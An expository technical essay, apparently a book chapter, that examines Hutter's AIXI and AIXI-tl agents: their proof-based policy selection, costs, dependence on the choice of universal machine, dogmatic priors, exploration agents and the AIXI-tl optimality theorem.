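Because the sum has no time limit, AIXI-tl can take account of an environment program that is too slow to run. In the box example, program 110 needs a million steps to print green, and the agent with the time-limited mixture had to ignore it because $t$ was 1,000. A policy program for AIXI-tl can open box B after a green light and claim 3/8, the weight of 1/8 multiplied by the reward of 3. It can print this within a few steps because it does not run program 110.

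The proof of VA(p) has to establish that program 110 would print green and put a reward of 3 in box B. If program 110 spends most of its million steps counting in a loop, a proof of a few lines may show what happens at the end. A policy program that opens box A can claim at most 1/4, so AIXI-tl opens box B, as AIXI does. If $l_P$ is too small for the proof about program 110, the best provable claim is the 1/4 for box A.

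Hutter regards this as an advantage of using proofs. The environment programs that contribute most to the ξ-value are short, but they may be very slow. A proof can establish a high lower bound without running them. He compares this to having a short, slow program for the digits of π and a proof that a longer, faster program is equivalent. Given the proof, we can use the fast program and ignore the slow one.

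Katayama's main criticism of AIXI-tl is that it limits the length of the environment's description, which may be a problem when the size of the universe is unknown. This is true of the time-limited mixture, but AIXI-tl does not limit the length of environment programs. A 1,000-bit environment program is still part of the sum, and no rule prevents a proof from referring to it. A 20-bit policy program cannot store such an environment, but it can use any information about the environment in the history. The bound $l$ therefore limits how complicated the agent's policy can be before it reads its input, but not how complicated the world can be.

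With larger bounds, provable claims can come as close as one likes to the highest possible ξ-value. Hutter's argument relies on this value being lower semicomputable. Let $p_i$ be a program that, in each cycle, computes lower bounds on the value for $i$ steps, claims the bound it has reached and takes the corresponding action. Hutter states that VA($p_i$) is provable for every $i$ and that the claims converge to the optimum as $i$ grows. Some cycles may need a much larger $i$ than others, but AIXI-tl can choose a different program in each cycle.

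This led Hutter to expect, without offering a proof, that AIXI-tl's behaviour converges to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three bounds increase. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a universal machine for which the list of accepted programs stays empty, whatever the bounds, so Hutter's expectation cannot hold for every machine. The paper also calls AIXI-tl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation to AIXI. An ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, so one could run the algorithm that approximates it and stop after a fixed time. The resulting agent is computable, needs no proofs and converges to AIXI as the time limit grows.

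### What the algorithm costs

In each cycle AIXI-tl runs at most $2^l$ programs for at most $t$ steps each, so the computation time per cycle is of order $2^l \cdot t$. With $l = 20$ and $t = 10^6$, this is about $10^{12}$ steps, and a computer running a billion steps per second would need about 17 minutes to choose one action. Twenty bits is very short for a program, and each additional bit doubles the time.

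The time per cycle no longer includes the factor $|A|^h \cdot |E|^h$ from the time-limited mixture. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 50 cycles, that factor is $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$. AIXI-tl avoids it by leaving the planning to the policy programs. Each has only $t$ steps, so it needs a more efficient method than examining every possible future.

The setup is far more expensive. Hutter allows of order $l_P^2$ steps to check one string of length $l_P$, and there are $2^{l_P}$ strings, so the setup time is of order

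$$l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$$

For $l_P = 100$, this is $10^4 \times 1.3 \times 10^{30}$, or about $10^{34}$ steps. A machine that carried out $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 400 million years. With the values of $l$ and $t$ above, the agent would have to act for about $10^{22}$ cycles before it had used as many steps acting as it used on the setup. Hutter acknowledges that this limits the practical significance of his bound on the time per cycle.

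Real proofs would be much longer than 100 bits, which is only enough for about 12 characters of ordinary text. The last line alone has to contain the program $p$ and the statement VA(p), and Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than the length of that statement. If a proof had 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, it would be 8,000 bits long, and the setup would take about $10^{2416}$ steps.

Since the setup happens only once, it can in principle include work that would be far too slow to do during a cycle. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two large primes that were multiplied to make the public key. If $l$ is large enough, some program on the list already contains the two primes for a given key. It can multiply them, confirm that the product matches the key in its input, and then decrypt the message quickly. Hutter adds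 that no practical setup time would be long enough for this.

The algorithm is short, although the computation it describes is enormous. Apart from a fixed part, which contains the universal machine and the rules of the formal system, it only has to store the three bounds, so Hutter says its length is of order $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$. For example, bounds of 20, 1,000,000 and 100 take up 32 bits in binary.

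## Does the agent generate the programs itself?

The algorithm for AIXI-tl fits in a few lines, yet it works through as many as $2^l$ programs. Whether the agent generates these programs depends on what "generate" means. A definition can generate a set, as "the prime numbers below a million" picks out 78,498 numbers without anyone writing them down. A loop can generate a list, as when a computer counts from one to a million. A person can generate an idea in response to evidence that her existing ideas do not explain.

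AIXI's environment programs come from a definition. AIXI is a function whose formula determines an action for each history, just as a formula can determine the square root of 2, so it has no steps in which to generate programs. A computer that approximates AIXI by dovetailing does list the programs one after another, but that listing is part of the approximation. Similarly, Hutter writes that "no explicit learning procedure is necessary", since the universal mixture converges to the true distribution by itself.

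A loop generates AIXI-tl's full list of policy programs before the first percept, so the list cannot depend on the environment. A copy that plays chess and a copy that runs a greenhouse use the same list throughout and differ only in which program they follow in each cycle.

Neither agent builds new candidates in response to evidence, although a policy program on AIXI-tl's list may do so. Each policy program has $t$ steps per cycle and a work tape that keeps its contents between cycles. It could fit a model to the history, detect that the model fails and write a better one on its tape. If AIXI-tl followed that program, it would appear to invent theories, but its list would stay the same.

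### What Hutter says about it

Some of Hutter's wording makes it sound as though the agents assemble programs to suit the problem. In a discussion of which AI methods his agents include, he writes that AIXI "has to construct short codes" of the environment's behaviour and that AIXI-tl "has to construct short action programs".

The sentence cannot be literally true of AIXI, which carries out no process. Hutter uses it to suggest that AI methods missing from his formulas might be found inside the programs if someone analysed them, and he calls this "pure speculation". The algorithm he gives a few pages later begins by creating every string of $l_P$ bits. In his remarks on it, he says that AIXI-tl's proofs come from "blind exhaustive search".

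In the same remarks, Hutter compares AIXI-tl with human thinking. A person facing a decision considers several reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows and chooses the best. Hutter says that AIXI-tl imitates this, except that it must prove its estimates and check every program up to the length limit. He considers it inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in the quality of its actions. But a person first has to think of possible reactions, and usually thinks of only a few. AIXI-tl avoids this step by considering every program within its limits.

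Hutter calls running all programs within given limits "a well-known elementary idea" and says that the crucial part of his work was the criterion for selecting among them. He also proposes, as future work, finding cleverer ways to select programs and prove VA(p) than "mere enumeration". This proposal would make little sense if AIXI-tl already designed programs to suit its task.

### How early readers understood the search

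In November 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explained AIXI-tl on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Hutter's website keeps part of the exchange as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel described AIXI-tl as "searching the space of all programs of length L", rating every program, and then running the top-rated one.

Goertzel correctly described AIXI-tl's candidates as programs that the agent could run to act, whereas many later descriptions have AIXI-tl listing short, fast hypotheses about the environment. He also made clear that the search tries everything. But "finally choosing the best one" suggests a single final choice, while AIXI-tl runs its whole list in every cycle and can follow a different program each time. The message also doesn't mention proofs, so it leaves out the selection criterion that Hutter thought crucial. Goertzel attributed the large constants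 in Hutter's theorem to the overhead of trying every other program. This explains the factor of $2^l$ in each cycle, but the larger setup time comes from checking whether strings are proofs.

Elsewhere in the message Goertzel sketched a simple system that would behave somewhat like AIXI-tl. It records everything that happens, and a "metaprogram" searches all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected value given the record, then installs it as the main program. The search takes place after the data arrive, so the choice depends on the evidence, but the candidates still come from a fixed set. The sketch also assumes that the metaprogram can calculate expected value. It cannot do this with the universal mixture, which is why Hutter needed proofs.

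Another participant estimated that the exponent in the running time could be small enough in practice to allow human-level AI on ordinary chips. In AIXI-tl the exponent is the program length $l$, so the estimate could hold there only if a very short program were enough for human-level intelligence.

### Where the information comes from

The list of all 1,000-bit strings has $2^{1000}$ entries, but describing it takes only a fixed instruction to count and the number 1,000, which is ten bits long in binary. A typical entry takes about 1,000 bits to describe, because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The list therefore contains much less information than most of its entries.

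This is why AIXI-tl's code grows only with the logarithm of its bounds. Raising $l$ from 1,000 to 2,000 adds one bit to the code and multiplies the number of possible programs by $2^{1000}$. The information that singles out one program comes from elsewhere:

- The universal machine determines what each string does when it runs.
- The axioms and rules of the formal logic determine which claims are provable.
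- The three bounds determine which programs and proofs are too long and which programs are too slow.
- The percepts determine how valuable each policy is in the present situation.

Before the first percept, the agent has only the machine, the logic and the bounds. Suppose it faces a safe that opens with a random 1,000-bit password, and $l$ is large enough for a policy program to contain a password. The candidates then include a program for every possible password, so the right one is among them, but nothing in AIXI-tl's code favours it. If an observation reveals the password, a very short policy can open the safe by copying the password from the history.

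Computation can also extract information that the percepts contain only implicitly. For example, a public RSA key determines its two secret primes. Hutter says that decryption is easy for AIXI, which needs little information beyond the key and whose computing time is not counted. He considers this separation between the data and the time an agent needs one of the key insights of his theory.

A designer can also supply knowledge through the percepts. Suppose an environment takes 10,000 bits to describe, but a text in the first observation leaves only 200 bits for the agent to discover. The main part of Hutter's bound on prediction errors then shrinks by a factor of 50, because it depends only on the remaining bits. He admits it would be "cheating" to supply special-purpose algorithms in this way and then say the agent had none. He concludes that there is no sharp boundary between building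 an agent and training it.

Hutter's main reservation about his approach concerns information that no short program could find in a reasonable time. His example is Gregory Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program. Ω is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ that halt.

The digits of Ω contain answers to the halting problem. Suppose its first three binary digits are 101, so that Ω lies between 5/8 and 6/8. A computer can dovetail all programs and add up the weights of those that halt. Once the total passes 5/8, any program of at most three bits that is still running will run forever, because it has a weight of at least 1/8 and halting would push the total past 6/8. In the same way, the first $n$ digits determine which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. A computer can approach Ω from below, but the time it needs for $n$ digits grows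 faster than any computable function of $n$.

Hutter suggests that evolution, with its enormous computing power, may have stored something like Ω in our genes, where it guides human reasoning. If so, a short algorithm might take far too long to become intelligent. Engineers could copy the information from genes or brains into an AI system, but the theory would then be missing the important part of intelligence.

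He offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence for it. If evolution is a computable process, it has no special access to the digits of Ω. But the worry does not depend on Ω, because evolution may have carried out a very long computation and kept the results. If an intelligent policy needed 1,000 bits of such results, $l$ would have to be at least 1,000, and AIXI-tl might have to run as many as $2^{1000}$ programs in every cycle.

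### Adding a hypothesis later

Most reasoners cannot start with a complete list. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all test positive.

If the inspector started with equal probabilities, the results favour "no precautions" by 3.2 million to one. But even under that hypothesis, five positives had a chance of only 1 in 3,125. She begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would come out positive whatever she tested.

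A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule revises it by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this happens to any hypothesis the reasoner formulates later. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

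Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, which is only the claim that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. Any new hypothesis starts out as part of the catch-all. In one version of their proposal, the reasoner chooses a probability $p$ for the new hypothesis and multiplies the probabilities of the older ones by $1-p$. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a probability of 0.9, the two hypotheses about the kitchen share the remaining 0.1, still in the ratio of 3.2 million to one.

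An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth converges on correct predictions with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the open-minded versions lose this guarantee, even after someone has added the true hypothesis, because a stream of false hypotheses, each fitted to the data so far, can keep misleading the reasoner.

To restore a version of the guarantee, Sterkenburg and de Heide limit the probabilities that new hypotheses can receive. They also treat old evidence as neutral, by assuming that a new hypothesis predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did. The five dishes would then give the inspector no more reason to suspect her strips. But Wenmackers and Romeijn think it reasonable for her to treat the old results as support and order no more food.

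These rules govern whether to admit a hypothesis after someone has proposed it. Sterkenburg and de Heide explicitly leave aside how people come up with hypotheses. They mention a remark from the statistical literature that reasoning within a model is mere calculation, while constructing the model requires thinking.

### Does a universal list solve the problem?

AIXI needs no rule for adding new hypotheses. Every computable hypothesis is on its list with a weight from the start, so anyone who proposes one is only pointing to an existing entry. Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff's widow, writes that the universal prior contains the "complete universe of theories". She adds that in a finite world, one can measure new hypotheses and add them as they arise instead of starting with them all.

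Suppose, in the inspector's case, for example, that describing the contaminated strips takes ten bits more than describing either state of the kitchen. The contamination hypothesis then starts with about a thousandth of the weight of either other hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a positive test | Starting weight (relative) | Share after four positives | Share after five positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
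| Precautions | 1% | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| No precautions | 20% | 1 | 62% | 25% |
| Contaminated strips | 100% | 1/1024 | 38% | 75% |

The fifth dish makes contamination the leading hypothesis. If the inspector thinks of it only after the fifth dish, she can still calculate the same 75%, because its weight depends on the length of its description, not on when she thought of it. Old evidence can therefore support the new hypothesis. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, which also limits the total weight of tailor-made hypotheses that merely store the record, however many there are.

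In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter lists old evidence and ad hoc hypotheses among the problems he has argued Solomonoff's theory overcomes. He concedes that his arguments are "likely not yet sufficient to convince" the scientific world.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that even a list of every computable hypothesis assumes that a computable process generates the data. This assumption is very broad but hard to evaluate. Once we accept an uncomputable predictor, we could also choose a different list, containing only the computable probability measures. Sterkenburg thinks this is a more natural assumption about the world than AIXI's semicomputable semimeasures.

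He also revives an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. It applies the construction that defeats any list of the computable measures to a single computable predictor. If each new bit is one that the predictor considers no more likely than not, the predictor never learns the sequence. Every predictor that we could run therefore misses some computable pattern.

Approximating the mixture brings back the problem of new theories. A real computer has to stop its approximation to act. Sterkenburg points out that if the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is also computable and so no longer universal. In the earlier box example, a computer that stops after 1,000 steps gives no weight to the slow program 110. If the computer later runs for longer, the program enters the calculation as a new hypothesis would. The universal mixture provides a rule for setting the program's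 weight, which the inspector didn't have. But the program enters once the computer has run for long enough, whether or not the evidence gave a reason to look for it.

One response is to list prediction methods instead of possible worlds. The methods people can use are plausibly all computable, even though nature may not be. Sterkenburg considers a mixture of all computable predictors and measures its loss in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the data. If a predictor has weight $2^{-20}$, the mixture always gives the data at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that predictor does. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most 20 bits greater than the predictor's on any sequence, even an uncomputable one. However, by Putnam's argument, the mixture is not itself one of the computable predictors it combines.

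Hutter similarly listed policy programs for AIXI-tl instead of environment programs. AIXI-tl is computable, but running the whole list can take about $2^l$ times the per-program time limit, so AIXI-tl too can fall outside its own list. It also has no rule for adding candidates. A policy program that is too long, or whose proof is too long, stays off the list whatever the agent observes.

Sterkenburg doubts that universality gives much guidance to people who build learning systems. Any computable method counts as an approximation to the universal mixture for some choice of machine and bounds, since the machine can be built to run only that method within those bounds. In his view, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. A designer still has to decide which hypotheses to include first, and universality gives no reason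 to prefer one order to another.

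## How much depends on the choice of programming language?

Someone has to choose the universal machine $U$ before AIXI or AIXI-tl can have a list of programs. The machine determines how many bits each program takes, and so how much weight AIXI gives each environment and which policy programs fit within AIXI-tl's length limit. The theory does not single out a machine. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines the universal mixture "with respect to a fixed universal monotone Turing machine".

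Hutter nevertheless called his theory "parameter-free" in 2003 and AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free". The choice of machine is a minor exception only if a different choice would change little.

### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can imitate any other machine if it first reads a suitable program, which works as a translator. Let $V$ be a second universal machine, and let $c$ be the length of the shortest translator that makes $U$ imitate $V$. With the translator in front of it, any program for $V$ produces the same output on $U$. If $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$, then

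$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) conclude that the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is nearly independent of the machine. They expect $c$ to be small for reasonable machines.

Adding a constant number of bits to an environment's length divides its weight by a constant factor. Suppose the translator from $V$ to $U$ has 100 bits and an environment takes 50 bits on $V$. The environment then takes at most 150 bits on $U$, so its weight may fall from $2^{-50}$ to $2^{-150}$, a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A second translator, from $U$ to $V$, limits how much weight an environment can gain. If it also has 100 bits, one environment may lose a factor of $2^{100}$ while another gains the same factor, so the odds between them can change by a factor of up to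 $2^{200}$.

The two translators can have very different lengths. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) takes a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine. He then builds a machine that prints this string if the first input bit is 0, and runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would if the first bit is 1. The new machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the new one. Switching from the ordinary machine to the new one raises the string's probability from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to more than 1/2.

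### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

A predictor that used Müller's strange machine would begin by predicting his million-bit string. If the real data were different, the first wrong bit would rule out program 0. The remaining programs are those of the ordinary machine, all with half their usual weight, so the predictor would continue as if it had used the ordinary machine from the start.

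Recovery takes longer when the true hypothesis starts with too little weight, but it still happens. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every bit correctly, and a rival with $2^{100}$ times its weight treats every bit as a coin flip. Each new bit halves the rival's advantage, so the two have equal weight after 100 bits. If the shortest program for the true hypothesis is 100 bits longer, Hutter's bound on the total squared error over an infinite future rises by only about 35.

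This works because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives, whereas an agent's data depend on its actions. Suppose a blue lever gives a reward of 0.3 in every cycle, and the agent has never pulled the red lever. Under the "jackpot" hypothesis, pulling the red lever once brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Under the "breakdown" hypothesis, it brings a reward of 0 in every later cycle, whatever the agent does next.

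| Machine | Program for jackpot | Program for breakdown | Expected reward per cycle after pulling red | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 40 bits | 40 bits | 0.5 | red |
| $U$ | 50 bits | 40 bits | about 0.001 | blue |

With machine $V$, AIXI pulls the red lever and learns which hypothesis is true. With machine $U$, it pulls the blue lever, for which both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.3. Neither hypothesis loses weight, so AIXI has the same reasons to pull the blue lever after a billion cycles as at the start, and a difference of ten bits determines its behaviour permanently.

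This works so easily only if the danger is irreversible. If AIXI could lose only one cycle's reward by pulling the red lever, it would try the lever whenever more than about 440 cycles remained, because even a 1 in 1,025 chance of the jackpot would be worth the loss.

AIXI's beliefs about the blue lever are correct, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that such an agent learns the value of only the actions it takes.

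### The claims for AIXI

The weakest claim for AIXI is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that the best policy under a mixture is always Pareto optimal. If another policy did better in one environment and no worse in the rest, its weighted average would be higher, so the first policy would not be the best.

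A second claim is that AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on a scale that Legg and Hutter proposed. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ runs over the computable environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. AIXI scores highest by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the most in every individual environment.

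The third claim concerns learning. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best achievable average in every environment in the class. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the best policy under a mixture of that class is too. One such class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see the current state and can always get back to any state it has left.

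This theorem does not cover the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for that class. For example, in one environment going left at the start brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, while in another the rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it fails in one of the two. The guarantee holds for an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes, but not for AIXI, whose mixture contains every computable environment. Legg and Hutter blur this distinction when they write that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising.

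### Dogmatic machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a suitable machine can hold AIXI to almost any policy. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, which may be as foolish as always doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever. Then choose a small number ε and form the new mixture

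$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is universal because every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probability to every percept, so their shares never change. If ε is 0.01, $\nu$ has a share of about 99% and ξ about 1%. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. If following $\pi$ is worth 0.3, AIXI follows it. AIXI can depart from $\pi$ only when the expected value of following it has fallen to about 0.01 or less.

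For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. A dogmatic machine can make AIXI follow this policy, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

The invariance theorem offers little protection against a bad choice of language. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can also be fairly short if the policy is simple. A predictor would recover from a seven-bit handicap after a few observations.

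Their other bad machine makes AIXI indifferent between all actions, provided AIXI has a lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions, left and right. Every program on this machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the agent's action to the rest of the program. If it is 0, the action is passed on unchanged. With a lifetime of one cycle, each old program appears twice with equal weight, and whatever one copy does after "left", the other does after "right". The two actions therefore have the same expected reward. With $m$ extra bits the same holds for all $m$ cycles, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt if the lifetime increases.

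### What happens to the optimality claims

The dogmatic prior also undermines the intelligence scale. Suppose we measure intelligence with an ordinary machine. The policy that minimises expected reward has the lowest possible score. It is uncomputable, but a finite table can store its actions for, say, the first thousand cycles, and an agent that follows the table is computable. If later rewards count for little enough, this agent scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter then choose a dogmatic machine that makes AIXI follow the agent's policy. The resulting AIXI fully satisfies the definition and scores within any chosen distance of the minimum.

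The same trick works in reverse. For any computable policy, there is a machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. With the right machine, even an agent that does nothing is almost the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI still has the top score when the scale uses AIXI's own machine, but this does little to set it apart from computable agents, since the machine could have been chosen to favor any one of them.

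Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy behaves differently from a policy $\pi$, the two choose different actions after some history. Some environment replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better in this environment, so the other policy doesn't dominate it. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. An agent that always takes the same action is therefore Pareto optimal, as AIXI is.

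Leike and Hutter conclude that no objective and non-trivial optimality result for AIXI remains, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. Their proofs show that bad machines exist, but don't show that a machine chosen for its simplicity would be bad. Defending AIXI on those grounds would require a way to tell good machines from bad ones.

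### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find one without relying on anybody's taste. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, as his million-bit example suggests. After reading one bit of input, a universal machine may behave from then on like a different machine. If the bits come from coin flips, this produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine, and one could use these weights to average over all the machines.

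Müller proved that the walk has no stable pattern. He built an endless chain of universal machines in which the $i$th machine leads to the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.29, so a walk that reaches the start of the chain has at least that chance of never coming back.

The method does work for some smaller sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Renaming the outputs of every machine in the set by the same fixed scheme produces another set that works equally well but gives different probabilities. Müller argues that this ambiguity would defeat any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine, but his theorem covers only his own construction.

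Leike and Hutter consider a simpler test, in which a machine counts as natural if there are short translators between it and a reference machine. They object that someone then has to choose the reference machine.

One can also pick a simple machine and test it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical intelligence test by sampling random programs from a machine based on the tiny programming language BF. They describe dependence on the machine as "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. The test behaved sensibly, and small modifications to the machine did not change the results qualitatively, but they tried only this machine and acknowledge that it is a single data point.

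More recent work has not settled the matter. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That supports halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length, but it doesn't determine which programming language to measure the length in. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* concedes that objective optimality is difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in so many environments.

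*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that also predict their own actions. If their hypotheses include the truth, such agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each one's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. They may still hold mistaken beliefs about actions nobody takes. The prior also matters more in this theory, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of dissimilar ones. An agent may therefore treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that others will cooperate. The strength of that evidence depends on how much shorter the description is, which again depends on the machine.

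### Making the agent explore

The other reply is to change the agent. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI explores too little on any machine. In his example, AIXI can get a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, while exploring means going a long stretch without reward. Eventually it stops exploring permanently, so it misses any later change in the environment that would make exploring lead to a reward of 1 forever.

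Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds the missing exploration. It calculates the most information it can expect to gain by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while, and otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time. In the lever example with machine $U$, the expected information gain from pulling the red lever is only about 0.011 bits, because the agent already assigns a probability of almost 1 to a breakdown. The threshold eventually drops below this value, and BayesExp pulls the lever.

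BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of machine, meaning that the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its policy, averaged over all cycles so far, converges to zero. If the jackpot hypothesis is true, BayesExp eventually finds the jackpot and AIXI never does.

If the breakdown hypothesis is true, BayesExp destroys its only source of reward. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares it with the best that any agent could do from its current position, and after a breakdown no agent could earn any reward. Leike and Hutter warn that the agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For this reason, they doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion.

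*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses an alternative called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the lever example, each draw would give the agent about a 1 in 1,025 chance of pulling the red lever, so it too would eventually pull it. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the discounting of later rewards meets minor conditions, its average loss compared with the best policy in hindsight shrinks to zero. This result does not cover the lever example, because the agent cannot recover from the breakdown.

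### The machine in AIXI-tl

AIXI-tl depends on the machine in two ways. The machine defines the ξ-value, the standard every claim has to meet, and determines how long each policy program is.

A dogmatic machine distorts the ξ-value, the standard that limits what programs can validly claim. If ε is 0.01, a policy that departs from the prescribed one has a true ξ-value of at most about 1% of the value of a perfect score, so no program that recommends such a departure can validly claim more. If a program on the list recommends the prescribed action and can prove a higher claim, AIXI-tl follows it. The proofs are correct, but they only establish that claims don't exceed the ξ-value on this machine.

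The choice of language can determine whether AIXI-tl considers a policy at all, because the length limit $l$ excludes longer programs. Suppose a good chess policy takes 18 bits on machine $V$, and $l$ is 20. On machine $U$, with a 100-bit translator, the same policy may take 118 bits, in which case AIXI-tl leaves it out. To be sure of including it, the designer would have to raise $l$ to 118, which multiplies the bound on the computation time per cycle by $2^{98}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. In AIXI, an environment program that became 100 bits longer would keep a tiny weight, and evidence could restore its influence.

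AIXI-tl can even fail on a machine that gives the same outputs as a good one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes such a machine, which keeps AIXI-tl's list empty. In cycle $k$, the machine first spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it finds one, it makes the policy program output a value estimate of 2, which is too high because no value can exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the program as usual.

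If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so every program has the same output and the same length as before. But a proof of VA(p) for any program $p$ would now prove that the search never succeeds, and so that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if AIXI-tl uses these axioms for its proofs, it never accepts a program. Adding the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom would solve the problem for this machine, but a machine constructed the same way for the stronger system would have the same problem.

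## What does the optimality theorem for AIXI-tl prove?

The summary of Hutter's 2004 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI-tl superior to every other agent within the same limits on time and length. The theorem behind this claim adds another condition and uses "superior" in a special sense. The theorem remains true even on the machine that keeps AIXI-tl's list empty, because no program there meets the theorem's conditions.

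### The theorem and its proof

In every cycle, each policy program prints an action and a claimed value $w$, and AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest claim. Hutter calls a program $p$ effectively more or equally intelligent than a program $p'$ if $p$ always claims at least as much:

$$p \succeq^c p' \iff w_k^{p}(h) \ge w_k^{p'}(h) \ \text{ for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h$$

This order does not rank every pair of programs. If one chess program prints higher claims in openings and another prints higher claims in endgames, neither is effectively more intelligent. Two programs that always print the same claims rank equally, even if they take different actions.

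Theorem 14 in Hutter's paper of 2003 states that AIXI-tl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any policy program $p$ that meets three conditions:

- $p$ is at most $l$ bits long.
- $p$ takes at most $t$ steps in each cycle.
- VA(p), the statement that $p$ never claims more than its true ξ-value, has a proof of length at most $l_P$.

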